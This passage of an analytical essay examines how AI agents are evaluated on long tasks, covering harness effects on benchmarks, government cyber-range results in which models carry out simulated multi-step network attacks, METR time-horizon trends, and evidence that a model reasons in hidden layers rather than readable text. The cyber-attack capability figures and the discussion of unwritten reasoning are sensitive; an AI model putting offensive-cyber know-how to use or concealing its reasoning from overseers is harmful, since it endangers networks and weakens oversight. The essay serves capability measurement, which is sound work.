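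Harnesses can also change which model scores higher. On Terminal-Bench, according to *Finding the Right Fit*, Claude beat GPT in the OpenHands harness but lost in the other three configurable harnesses, by as much as 30 points. *When Agents Fail* (2026) also reports such reversals. But on the long AI research tasks in *Beyond Final Scores* (2026), Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 ranked in the same order in every harness. There the harness mainly affected how consistent a model was across attempts.

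*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) argues that the harness is the main limit on long tasks, because it controls how an agent recovers and stays on course. The results from METR and from Liu and Han seem to conflict with that as a general rule. They better fit the idea that most decent harnesses work about equally well for a strong model, while a badly matched one can greatly reduce its performance. A lead of a few points for a new model in a new harness is therefore weak evidence that the model improved.

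### Dividing the credit

Chen and colleagues say the most consequential open measurement problem they found is how to divide credit between the model and the harness. Their survey contains far more work on harnesses than on making the basic agent loop reliable, but they note that this may only mean that harnesses are easier to change. They found no controlled comparison that would settle the question.

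The crossed tests supply part of one, and they show why a single percentage is hard to give. Liu and Han's models include DeepSeek-V4-Flash and its replacement, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. On the 45 hardest tasks, they solved the following numbers, averaged where there was more than one run:

| Model | mini-SWE-agent | Claude Code | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 22 | 22 | 19 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 20.5 | 23.5 | 27 |

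The new model solved eight more tasks than the old one in OpenCode, 1.5 more in Claude Code and 1.5 fewer in mini-SWE-agent. Now suppose a team moves from the old model in mini-SWE-agent to the new model in OpenCode, and goes from 22 tasks to 27. If it changes the model first, the model gets credit for −1.5 tasks and the harness for 6.5. If it changes the harness first, the harness gets −3 and the model gets 8. (With so few tasks and runs, chance could account for much of this, but the arithmetic would be the same with exact figures.)

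*MedicalHarness* (2026) divides the variation in scores between the model, the harness, their interaction and differences between reruns, then counts the interaction as part of the harness's share. That method attributes 71% of the variation in the mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode columns above to the harness, ignoring reruns. Counting the interaction as part of the model's share instead would attribute 92% to the model.

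*Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) reports that the range across eight models was 5.2 times the range across four harnesses, which is good evidence that the choice of model matters more on average than the choice of harness. But the formula behind this comparison adds one number for the model and one for the harness, with no term for how well the two fit together, so it can't show how much of a model's score depends on that fit.

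The match between model and harness matters partly because developers usually train a model with one main harness in mind. Liu and Han cite a study in which models fine-tuned on runs from one harness lost as many as 29 points in another, while the base models varied far less. A model trained this way has learned habits that work only with certain software, and attributing those habits entirely to the model or to the harness would be arbitrary.

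### Do harness gains shrink as models improve?

If better models need less help, harness gains should shrink as models improve. In Yao and colleagues' tests, models with higher average scores showed less variation in score between harnesses, with a rank correlation of −0.76, or −0.67 without Qwen3.8-27B. Raschka passes on advice to remove some old instruction files, because newer models may find better solutions without them. Liu and Han cite a study in which 35 successive releases of one harness brought no significant gain for a fixed model, while token use nearly doubled.

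The pattern is weaker when only complete success counts. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest average score in Harness-Bench, and that score varied little between harnesses, but the share of tasks it completed in full differed by 9 points. The difference was 13.5 points for both GLM-5.3 models. Missing one requirement lowers the score only slightly when a test gives partial credit, but it can ruin a long task whose parts depend on each other.

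In Starace's results, the effect of the harness depends on how hard the questions are. With the faulty runs left out, the gap between the best and worst harness on the easier questions was 25 points for Haiku, 13 for the mid-sized Sonnet and 3 for Opus. On the harder questions, the gaps were 26, 22 and 28 points. The harness may stop mattering for tasks well within a model's ability and still matter for those near its limit. If so, harness gains could persist as models improve, because people will give the better models longer tasks. But the gap for Opus might be much smaller with its reasoning mode on, and nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with that setting.

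## Cyber-security tests: long attack simulations

Security researchers test how far an AI agent could get in a cyber-attack by running it on a cyber range, a simulated computer network where it can do no harm. Each step of an attack depends on earlier ones, because the agent can't use a machine it hasn't reached or a password it hasn't found. The range has a fixed goal, such as copying a file or disrupting a machine, so researchers can check whether the attack worked.

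The same models also take short tests of single skills, such as capture-the-flag challenges, in which the agent has to exploit a weakness in one system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. If a new model improves much more on whole attacks than on single skills, it may have got better at connecting the steps. *CyScenarioBench*, which introduces a benchmark from Irregular, a company that tests models' cyber skills, reports that models often do well on individual tasks but fail when they have to put them in sequence or repair their own errors.

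### Results on the 32-step range

The longest series of results comes from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). In March 2026 it published *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, which used two cyber ranges to test seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. One range simulates a corporate network with about 20 machines, and an attacker needs 32 steps to take it over completely. The other simulates an industrial control system and has seven steps.

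With a budget of 10 million tokens per run, the average number of steps completed on the corporate range rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6. The best single run, which had a larger budget, completed 22 steps. On the industrial range, the newest models averaged 1.2 to 1.4 of the seven steps and never completed more than three.

Models then improved quickly on the corporate range. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, and AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that it was the first model to finish the range. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* added results for a newer version of Mythos Preview and for GPT-5.5. Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 reproduces AISI's findings on an early version of that model.

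| Model | Token budget per run | Average steps (of 32) | Runs that finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 10 million | 1.7 | None |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 million | 9.8 | None |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 million | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview, first version | 100 million | 22 | 3 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | 100 million | – | 6 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 100 million | – | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100 million | – | 8 of 10 |

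Two important models are missing from the table. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives no result on AISI's ranges, and the cyber capability tests in Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 card, also from September 2026, don't include one either. Other long tests of Astra are described below.

AISI estimated in its March study that a human expert would need 14 hours to complete the corporate range, but raised the estimate to 20 hours in later posts without explaining the change. Anyone who measures models by human working time would credit the same model with 43% more time for finishing the range under the later estimate.

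Counting steps avoids that problem, but the steps aren't equally long either. According to the March study, the 22 steps of the best run correspond to about 6 of the 14 hours. The last ten steps account for the other 8 hours, an average of about 48 minutes each, compared with about 16 minutes for the first 22.

Results on the industrial range have been less consistent. The first version of Mythos Preview got stuck in the ordinary office computing part, so its failure showed little about its skill with industrial equipment. The newer version finished the range in 3 of 10 attempts. Neither Mythos 5 nor Opus 5 has finished it, although Opus 5 completed more steps on average than Mythos 5. Chance may explain some of this, but what a model needs for one long attack may also be of limited use in another.

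### What a larger token budget buys

In the March study, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of a plateau. The gain was log-linear, so each doubling of the budget added about the same number of steps. Opus 4.6 went from 9.8 steps to about 16, a little under two more steps per doubling.

If the line stayed straight, Opus 4.6 would need about a billion tokens to reach the 22 steps that Mythos Preview averaged with 100 million. By this rough comparison, using the newer model helped about as much as using ten times as many tokens. To average all 32 steps, Opus 4.6 would need roughly 40 billion tokens, but that is too far to extrapolate reliably.

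Older models gained much less from extra tokens. According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, many of them plateaued quickly because they struggled with state tracking, recovery from failures and long-range planning. Models from November 2025 onwards could benefit from budgets 10 to 50 times larger than evaluators usually allowed. Models solved about 8% of AISI's single-skill tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens, and AISI later found still higher scores at 100 million and above.

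That may be evidence of better planning and state tracking, but AISI did not measure either skill separately, and a plateau shows only that a model stopped making progress. The harness also contributed, because AISI gave the agents a tool that condensed their history to fit the context window. AISI couldn't say exactly how much of the gain came from the harness rather than the model, although models with the same type of harness differed in how well they used a large budget.

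Some of the gain may come from retrying failed steps. Suppose each attempt at a step has a 50% chance of working. With up to three attempts per step, the agent gets past a given step 87.5% of the time and finishes all 32 steps 1.4% of the time. With up to six attempts, it gets past each step 98.4% of the time and finishes 60% of the time, with no improvement in the model. The real gains are far more gradual, presumably because models fail some steps however many times they try.

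Retrying works only if the agent can tell that an attempt failed. The Decoder, a news site, reports that AISI found extra computation helps most where agents can check their own work, for example by testing an exploit, and hardly at all where feedback is missing or late. This fits the failure studies, in which agents recovered from mistakes far more often in software repair than in terminal tasks.

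The same report describes a power law linking the time a human expert needs for a task to the number of tokens an agent uses, based on 211 software tasks and 78 cyber tasks. A fixed token limit therefore cuts off long tasks first. An agent that ran out of tokens at step 20 may seem to have lost track of the task, even though it was still making progress.

### Applying the compounding formula

The first version of Mythos Preview finished 3 runs in 10. If all 32 steps were equally hard and independent, and the first failure ended the run, its step accuracy would be the 32nd root of 0.3:

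*p* = 0.3^(1/32) ≈ 0.963

Six finishes in ten imply a step accuracy of 98.4%, and Opus 5's eight in ten imply 99.3%.

A "step" here is one of AISI's 32 milestones, each of which may take an agent many actions and several fresh starts. The 96.3% is therefore the chance of passing a milestone before the budget runs out, not the share of the agent's individual actions that are correct.

The average number of completed steps provides a check on these assumptions. The chance of completing at least *k* steps is *p* to the power *k*, so the expected number is

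*p* + *p*² + … + *p*³² = *p*(1 − *p*³²) / (1 − *p*) ≈ 18

AISI observed an average of 22 steps per run, more than the formula predicts, because the failed runs got further than expected. The three complete runs account for 96 of the roughly 220 steps in all ten runs, which leaves about 18 steps for each of the seven failures. The formula, which assumes every step is equally hard, predicts about 12. The higher number would make sense if the early steps are easier.

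A few hard steps would explain the numbers just as well. Suppose 29 of the steps never fail, while steps 14, 21 and 28 each stop a third of the runs that reach them. About 30% of runs then finish, and the average is 22 steps. These positions are invented to fit the numbers. But if a few hard steps were the cause, a new model that learned the skills those three steps require would finish every run. It would seem much better at long tasks, even though its planning and state tracking had not changed.

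Other results suggest that such hard points exist. Under the formula, Opus 4.6's average of 16 steps implies that about a third of its runs should get beyond step 22, but none did in the March study. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes a similar case, in which the open-weight model GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled.

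### What ten runs can establish

One completed run proves that a model can finish the range, because lucky guessing would not get it through 32 dependent steps, but ten runs are far too few to measure how often it will succeed.

With 3 successes in 10, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from about 7% to 65%, which corresponds to a step accuracy of 92% to 98.7%. For 6 in 10, the interval runs from 26% to 88%. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good, a gap of three or more successes between them would appear 37% of the time. A gap as large as the one between 3 in 10 and Opus 5's 8 in 10 would appear about 7% of the time between equally good models.

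Ten runs are also too few to rule out that every step is equally hard. With a step accuracy of 97.6%, a model would average 22 steps, as observed, and finish 46% of its runs. Three or fewer finishes in ten would then happen about a quarter of the time.

The average number of steps completed is more informative than the number of finished runs, because it includes progress made in failed runs. The evidence also comes from more than one comparison. In the March study, each new generation outperformed the last at the same budget. The newer version of Mythos Preview also improved on both ranges. Luck is unlikely to explain a rise from 1.7 steps to 22, though it could explain much of the difference between two neighbouring models.

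Researchers would need about 42 runs of each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a true rise from 30% to 60%. AISI puts the cost of a 100-million-token run at about $85 for Opus 4.5 or 4.6, so 42 runs of each of two models would cost around $7,000. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), which introduces an open set of ranges, also found that results varied a lot between runs of the same system, and that agents struggled with long chains of steps after breaking in.

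### Single skills and whole attacks

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compared GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on single tasks and on the long scenarios of CyScenarioBench. The average success figures in the table seem at first to show a gain specific to long tasks.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Single tasks: network attack | 94% | 100% |
| Single tasks: finding and exploiting weaknesses | 85% | 100% |
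| Single tasks: avoiding detection | 51% | 52% |
| Long scenarios | 27% | 59% |

Astra also solved nine of the ten long scenarios at least once, compared with six for Sol, according to OpenAI.

The compounding formula shows why this is weak evidence for better planning. For success to rise from 27% to 59%, the error rate per step has to fall by a factor of about 2.5, however many steps the scenarios have. If they had 20 equal steps, step accuracy would have to rise from 93.7% to 97.4%. Improvements of that size are well within the range Irregular measured on single tasks. Its 22 single tasks can't distinguish a model that is right 97.4% of the time from one that is always right, so higher step accuracy alone could still explain the rise.

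A comparison of two Claude models is harder to explain by single skills. In a test of writing working exploits for known flaws in the Firefox browser, Opus 5 succeeded in 52% of trials and Mythos 5 in 88%, but AISI found the two comparable on the 32-step range. Skill at writing difficult exploits evidently didn't limit their results there. AISI builds its ranges around common weaknesses such as outdated software, configuration errors and reused credentials, so success may depend more on finding the weaknesses and keeping track of what each one gives access to. It may also depend on ordinary skills that both models have mastered.

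The advantage in single skills did go with an advantage on CyScenarioBench, where Mythos 5 solved 47.0% of the scenarios and Opus 5 33.7%. (Anthropic ran nine scenarios and Irregular's comparison of Astra and Sol used ten, so these figures aren't directly comparable with Astra's 59%.)

GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 are the closest thing to a matched pair. GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Opus 4.6 on AISI's single-skill tasks at all four levels of difficulty, but on the 32-step range it got only as far as the older Opus 4.5. We would expect this result if GLM-5.2 had the same cyber skills as Opus 4.6 but was worse at sustaining a long attack.

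AISI is rightly more cautious, saying that a run's record can't show whether a model stalled because it lacked the skill for a particular step or because it couldn't keep up its planning and execution. AISI also gives the comparison less weight because it has only a few ranges. Some of GLM-5.2's disadvantage could come from the harness, which AISI did not tune for open-weight models.

A task that takes a human a long time doesn't always require a long chain of steps from an agent. AISI's six longest single-skill tasks would each take an expert more than eight hours. GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt within a limit of 2.5 million tokens each, and the sixth on every attempt once AISI removed the limit. But it finished the 20-hour corporate range in only 3 of 10 runs. A human may spend a day looking for one flaw that a model finds quickly, whereas the range requires dozens of successful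 steps in a row.

### What the comparisons can attribute

The effect of the token budget is the easiest to establish, because AISI ran the same models with small and large budgets. It is unknown whether the models used the extra tokens to plan further ahead, recheck the state of the network or repeat failed attempts.

AISI calls the later of the two Mythos Preview versions a newer checkpoint, which is a copy of the model's internal numbers saved at a particular point in training. Checkpoints of one model normally share an architecture, so if the rise from 3 to 6 finishes is real, further training probably produced it, whatever Mythos's architecture is. AISI points out that a notable jump in capability doesn't always need a new model release.

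Newer models do better than older ones with the same budget, but comparisons between generations don't show why. Each release changes several things at once, and a count of completed steps doesn't distinguish better planning from better state tracking.

### Ablations for a cyber range

Researchers could separate these explanations by changing what the agent knows while keeping the simulated network the same. The experiments would be harmless if researchers ran them only on a closed cyber range and published only the number of steps completed.

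Researchers could take a run that has reached step 16, save the state of every machine and continue from there many times. Half of the continuations would keep the agent's own history, and the other half would get a short, correct summary instead. Both groups would have the same number of tokens left and face the same remaining 16 steps, so any advantage for the summary group would have to come from how the history affects the agent. If both groups stall at the same step, the step itself is probably hard.

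As a baseline, the compounding formula gives an agent with 96.3% step accuracy a 55% chance of completing the last 16 steps. A much lower rate in both groups would suggest that the late steps are harder than average. Both groups should start from the same saved run, because runs that reach step 16 unaided are already the better ones.

A second experiment would give the agent, throughout the attack, a correct record of the machines it has reached, the access it has gained and the approaches that have failed. The record must not hint at what to do next, or it would supply part of the plan. A control group should get irrelevant text of the same length, as in Serval's ledger experiments. If the record helps an older model much more than a newer one on tasks of matched difficulty, the newer model has probably got better at keeping its own record.

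To test planning, the harness would instead give the agent the next milestone without explaining how to reach it. An agent that still fails lacks either the skill for that step or a correct view of the state. If it can't get past step 21 even with both the milestone and the record, it probably lacks the skill, and better planning and state tracking are unlikely to help it there.

Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag tasks from 2024, was an early example of this approach. It divides tasks into subtasks so that agents can attempt them with or without guidance. The subtasks mainly supply a plan, but they also show the agent roughly how far it has come, so comparing guided and unguided runs mixes the effects of planning and state tracking. Testing hints about the goal separately from hints about the state would avoid this.

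The last experiment would take away the agent's notes. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes an experimental feature of the Codex harness that lets the model keep notes when its context window fills up and search earlier windows. Previously, the harness repeatedly compressed the work into a summary, which could leave out why a fix had failed. Researchers could run Astra and an older model with full notes, with summaries only and with neither. If Astra's lead disappeared without notes, much of its advantage on long attacks would come from using them. If the lead remained, the notes could not be the main reason.

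None of these experiments changes the network's layers, so they can't test the architecture explanation directly, but they could narrow it down. If a looped model still beat an ordinary model when both had the correct plan and state, its extra computation would have to help with something other than planning or state tracking, such as making individual steps more reliable.

### Missing defenders

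AISI's ranges are easier than real networks. They are small, and the agent starts with access to the network and a stated goal. Every range also contains a path to the goal, which isn't true of every real system. AISI concludes that the best models can attack small, weakly protected company networks once they are inside, but draws no such conclusion about well-defended ones.

A newer range called Doing Life adds some basic protections, including anti-virus software on every machine. According to Anthropic's card, no model had finished all 23 steps. Opus 5 came closest, reaching step 22 in its best run, while Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview reached step 21 in theirs. On average, however, Opus 5 completed fewer steps than either of them.

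Doing Life still has no active defenders. The system records suspicious activity, but nobody acts on it. CyScenarioBench is more demanding in this respect because its scenarios include simulated employees, some more careful than others, and monitoring that responds to the agent. *AgentCyberRange* found that agents working against defences left signs that could expose them.

The lack of defenders makes the ranges less realistic and also affects what they measure. A failed attempt only uses up tokens, so a model can make up for poor planning by trying many things. It couldn't do this if a defender locked it out after a few suspicious actions. In the earlier example, cutting the number of attempts per step from six to three lowered the chance of finishing from 60% to 1.4%. A limit on attempts would affect a model much less if it chose the right action the first time, so ranges with defenders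 would distinguish careful planning from persistence better than the current ones do.

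## Observations of frontier models: the trend in task length, Claude Mythos and GPT-6 Astra

Cyber ranges cover one kind of work, and few exist. The best-known evidence that models can do longer tasks is METR's chart, which plots each model's time horizon against its release date. People have looked for signs of a new architecture in that trend and in the results of Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

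### How METR estimates a time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can score each one.

1. Skilled professionals do the task against the clock. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so times of one hour and four hours give a task length of two hours.
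2. The model, in a harness, attempts each task six times.
3. METR fits a curve that predicts the chance of success *p* from the task length *t*:

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *α* − *β* × log₂ *t*

4. The time horizon is the length at which *p* is 50%. The left side is then zero, so log₂ *t* = *α* / *β*.

*Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score*, an essay on the shape of these curves, lists the fitted values for several older models. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from 2025, *α* is 4.13 and *β* is 0.70, with *t* in minutes. Dividing *α* by *β* gives 5.9, so the horizon for a 50% chance of success is 2 to the power 5.9, or about 60 minutes. For an 80% chance, the left side of the equation is ln 4, or 1.39, and the horizon drops to 15 minutes.

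A two-hour horizon refers to how long a task takes a person, not how long the agent works. According to METR, agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, partly because they take fewer actions. Human time is therefore a poor measure of how many dependent steps a task involves. However, METR doesn't treat work as a long task just because there is a lot of it. It would count a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

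A model with a 50% success rate at a given task length may reliably complete some tasks of that length and reliably fail others. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. If each of the six runs per task had an independent 50% chance of success, all six would succeed on only one task in 64, so GPT-5's results at that length depended much more on the task than on luck.

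### The trend and its uncertainty

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) found that horizons had doubled every 131 days since 2023, with a confidence interval of 107 to 161 days. That is roughly a sevenfold increase per year, with a range of fivefold to elevenfold. Since 2019, the doubling time was about 196 days, or less than fourfold growth per year. For models since 2024 alone, it was 89 days.

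The horizons of individual models are much less certain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. By then models could do most of METR's tasks, so few were left to show where Opus 4.6 would fail. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

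The lengths of the longest tasks are uncertain too. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and used estimates for the rest. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked the analysis to allow for doubtful human times and failed human attempts. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

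Both results make sense, because an error that doubles all the horizons moves the whole line up without changing its slope. The slope would change if the error grew with task length, as it might if METR gave the harder tasks to its strongest professionals. ErnestScribbler could not test for that with the public data.

METR updated the chart in November 2026. In the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. The update added much longer tasks and some open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. Some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but models did worse on tasks that need judgement. METR's staff found none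 of the AI-designed evaluations useful.

### Does success fall at a constant rate?

Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, asked what kind of failure would produce METR's curves. The simplest possibility, which Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, tested, is that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human task time. If *T* is the 50% horizon, then

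success rate = 0.5^(*t* / *T*)

This is the compounding formula with minutes in place of steps. An agent that completes half of one-hour tasks should complete a quarter of two-hour tasks and a sixteenth of four-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon should be about 32% as long as its 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the formula predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, fairly close to the 15 minutes METR found.

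Ord judged by eye that this curve fitted METR's data about as well as METR's own, with one adjustable number instead of two. It fitted the human results less well. About half of the people succeeded at tasks of 1.5 hours, so the curve predicts that about 0.4% would succeed at 12 hours, but more than 20% did. (The paper gives the prediction as 6%, which is the curve's value at six hours.) This may be because people are better at repairing mistakes. Ord also pointed out that pooling people of different ability would produce the same slow decline, even if each person failed at a constant rate.

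*Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* offers a rival explanation, in which a longer task is harder because it is likelier to contain one very hard part. Give the task a number of random draws in proportion to its length, and give the model a number that reflects its ability. The model succeeds if the highest draw of all is one of its own. Every draw is equally likely to be the highest, so

success rate = model's draws / (model's draws + task's draws)

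The task and the model have the same number of draws at the 50% horizon. At 80%, the task must have a quarter as many draws as the model, so the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon. METR measured almost exactly this ratio for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but the match is looser across models. This account also leaves out failures on the easier parts of a task, as the essay acknowledges. Ord replied that it would be more natural to require the agent to pass a series of challenges of varying difficulty, and that he expected something to beat the constant rate eventually.

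Something soon did. In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepted a new analysis by Gus Hamilton, which adds a second number, *k*:

success rate = 0.5^((*t* / *T*)^*k*)

The failure rate is constant if *k* is 1 and falls as tasks get longer if *k* is below 1. Hamilton found that *k* clustered around 0.6 for AI models, significantly below 1 in every case, and was about 0.37 for people. The human figure implies a 22% success rate at 12 hours, which fits the data that the constant rate could not explain.

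The three formulas give similar results near the 50% horizon and very different ones far from it:

| Account | One tenth of the horizon | Half | Twice | Ten times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant failure rate | 93% | 71% | 25% | 0.1% |
| Falling failure rate (*k* = 0.6) | 84% | 63% | 35% | 6% |
| Hardest part decides | 91% | 67% | 33% | 9% |

METR's curve fits slightly better than Hamilton's, but we can't tell from the data which is right at the extremes. Ord notes that the 99% horizon is a twentieth as long on Hamilton's curve as on METR's.

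*k* hardly changed as models improved, which is the most interesting finding for explaining their progress. Newer models had lower failure rates at every length, in about the same proportion, as the plain account predicts. If they had mainly become better at recovering from mistakes or at keeping accurate records late in a task, one might expect their success on the longest tasks to have risen disproportionately and *k* to have fallen towards the human value.

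This is only weak support, though. The curves compare different tasks and don't show when an agent failed within a run, so they don't contradict the finding by Sinha and colleagues that models make more errors as a single task goes on. As Ord noted, a mixture of easy and hard tasks also produces a *k* below 1 without any recovery, and GPT-5's results show such a mixture. The curve would also move in the same way whether looping layers or training made every step more reliable.

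### Would a new architecture show up as a break in the trend?

If looped layers had removed a barrier to long tasks, the first looped model might have a horizon far above the trend line. But the measurements are uncertain enough that only a large departure from the trend would be detectable. The interval for Opus 4.6 spans a factor of 12.5, or about 16 months of progress at one doubling every 131 days. Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5, which had a horizon of about five hours, so the trend predicts about 7.5 hours for Opus 4.6. Its estimated horizon is 12 hours, but 7.5 is well inside the interval.

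The measured trend can also change while the models stay the same. When METR moved from its old set of tasks to the new one, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. The estimated task length for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57% and the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, mostly because of the new tasks and chance.

The same proportional increase in task length isn't equally hard at every length either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) uses the results of 26 models to estimate how difficult METR's 228 tasks are for AI. Difficulty barely rose between tasks that take humans two minutes and tasks that take them 30 minutes, but rose steadily outside that range. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. When a model gets past the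 two-to-30-minute range, its time horizon will seem to jump, whatever its architecture.

Even if progress did accelerate, reinforcement learning is a better-documented candidate cause than looping. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found faster progress on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Programs can check answers automatically in those fields, which makes them well suited to reinforcement learning. *METR Time Horizons* puts recent growth in time horizons at tenfold per year, compared with about threefold before 2024, and forecasts a slowdown in 2026 or 2027 as reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of computing budgets. Looping would not by itself favour tasks with checkable answers, so training better explains why the gains are concentrated in these fields.

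AI is also speeding up the research that produces new models. Newsroom America mentions a METR study suggesting that this may have doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic. If so, a change in the slope of the task-length trend could come from many ordinary improvements arriving sooner.

However, a smooth trend doesn't rule out a new architecture. The trend has continued through several changes in how developers build and train models, and looping could be one of the improvements that keep it going. The chart shows how quickly horizons grow but provides almost no evidence about which change caused the growth.

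### Claude Mythos and a graph-search score

People outside Anthropic proposed that Claude Mythos loops its layers. Their argument rests partly on a graph-search test. The prompt gives a long list of links between points, and the model has to find the points a given number of links away from the start. Mythos Preview scored about 80%, compared with 38.7% for Claude Opus 4.6.

The idea is reasonable because, in theory, a looped model needs very few sequential steps to search a network. Someone who expected looped models to exist would look for them in a result like this.

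But ordinary improvements could produce the same score. The links are spread through a very long prompt, so a model that is better at finding the right line will score higher even if it doesn't search any more deeply. A model that can write while it works can also keep a list of the points it has reached, which is state tracking in text. Developers can train both skills in an ordinary transformer.

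The size of the jump adds little. If a correct answer took 100 independent lookups and every one had to be right, a score of 38.7% would imply a step accuracy of 99.1%, and 80% would imply 99.8%. The error rate per lookup would have to fall by a factor of about four. That is a large improvement, but nothing about it requires a new kind of network. (A test that gives credit for partly correct answers would follow the formula only roughly.)

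The open-source project OpenMythos went further, with code for a looped model based on a guess at Mythos's design. The project could show that such a model can be built, but Geiping and colleagues had already built one. Because the code is based on the assumption that Mythos is looped, it can't be evidence that Mythos is.

Anthropic has published test results and safety assessments for Mythos but has not described how its layers are arranged. Mythos does well on long tasks, including the cyber range that it was the first model to finish, but without a confirmed architecture, these results can't be attributed to a particular design. A graph search test with written reasoning switched off would have been more informative, and researchers have run tests of that kind on Astra.

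### What OpenAI has said about Astra

There is much stronger evidence that GPT-6 Astra uses looping. *The Information* reported in early September 2026 that Astra uses recurrent depth. According to Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model*, the looping applies to part of the network. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and several colleagues criticised the report for causing undue alarm. They said OpenAI had limited its use of the looped design so that people could still read the model's reasoning, which nearly confirms that Astra uses some looping.

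Pachocki said that Astra's computation depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. That limits how much looping Astra could use but doesn't rule it out. If GPT-4 had 100 layers, for example, a looped model could store 80 layers and run 40 of them once and the other 40 four times, for a total depth of 200. An ordinary model with 200 separate layers would also fit his statement.

The statement also doesn't specify whether the figure is for a single token or a whole answer. The two counts would differ greatly if Astra's loops share an attention cache that passes unwritten results from one token to the next, but OpenAI has not said whether they do.

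Kahn reports that Pachocki promised more detail about the architecture later. OpenAI's launch post, which followed, credits "years of research and big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment" but does not describe the layers. Astra probably loops part of its network, but the public does not know which part or how many times.

### Calculating without written reasoning

Outsiders can't count Astra's layers, but they can test how much it works out before it writes anything. LatentMathBench does this with long lists of variable updates. Suppose *a* is 6, *b* is 2 and *c* is 5, and the list then reads:

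*b* = *a* − *b*

*c* = *c* + *b*

*a* = *c* − *a*

The values become 4, 9 and 3 in turn, each depending on the one before. The real lists are much longer. A comment at the end of each line prompts the model to work out the new value as it reads, and the model may reply only with the final value of one variable. The test's maker checked that the models had used no hidden reasoning tokens.

The score is the number of updates at which a model gets half of its answers right. Astra scored about four times as high as GPT-5.6 Sol, the next best of the OpenAI models tested, and seven times as high as GPT-4.

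Part of Astra's lead came from shortcuts. The original lists included multiplication and whole-number division, which often make earlier steps irrelevant. Dividing either 2 or 3 by 7 and rounding down gives 0, for example. Astra could therefore sometimes predict the final value without following the whole list. Two new versions removed this weakness. One uses only swaps, and the other uses addition, subtraction and a bit-by-bit operation called exclusive or. All the models scored lower on these, but Astra still managed roughly three times as many updates as the others.

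This is the best public evidence that Astra does something unusual inside its forward pass. Its lead came without written reasoning, so better notes and better tools can't explain it. But the result does not show that looping is responsible. The small transformers that Merrill and Sabharwal trained to track permutations needed about five extra layers to follow twice as many permutations. At that rate, tripling the length would take about eight extra layers and quadrupling it about ten. Astra could have gained those layers through looping or by being an ordinary deeper model, and either would be compatible with Pachocki's factor of two.

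That calculation assumes that Astra has learned to combine updates in parallel. If it processes them one at a time, three times as many updates would need about three times the depth. Pachocki's figure seems to rule that out, unless GPT-5.6 Sol is much shallower than GPT-4 or unwritten results carry over between tokens. The older models may also have had enough depth but never learned to use it, as was probably true of the Qwen3 models that failed at four rotations.

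The new versions may not need great depth either. If the swap test uses four variables, as the original did, a fixed number of layers can in principle handle a list of any length, because the problem becomes hard only with five or more variables. The test has also been tried on a narrow range of models. Its maker tried Anthropic's Fable models too, but Anthropic's systems blocked the requests, so nobody knows whether other developers' latest models would match Astra.

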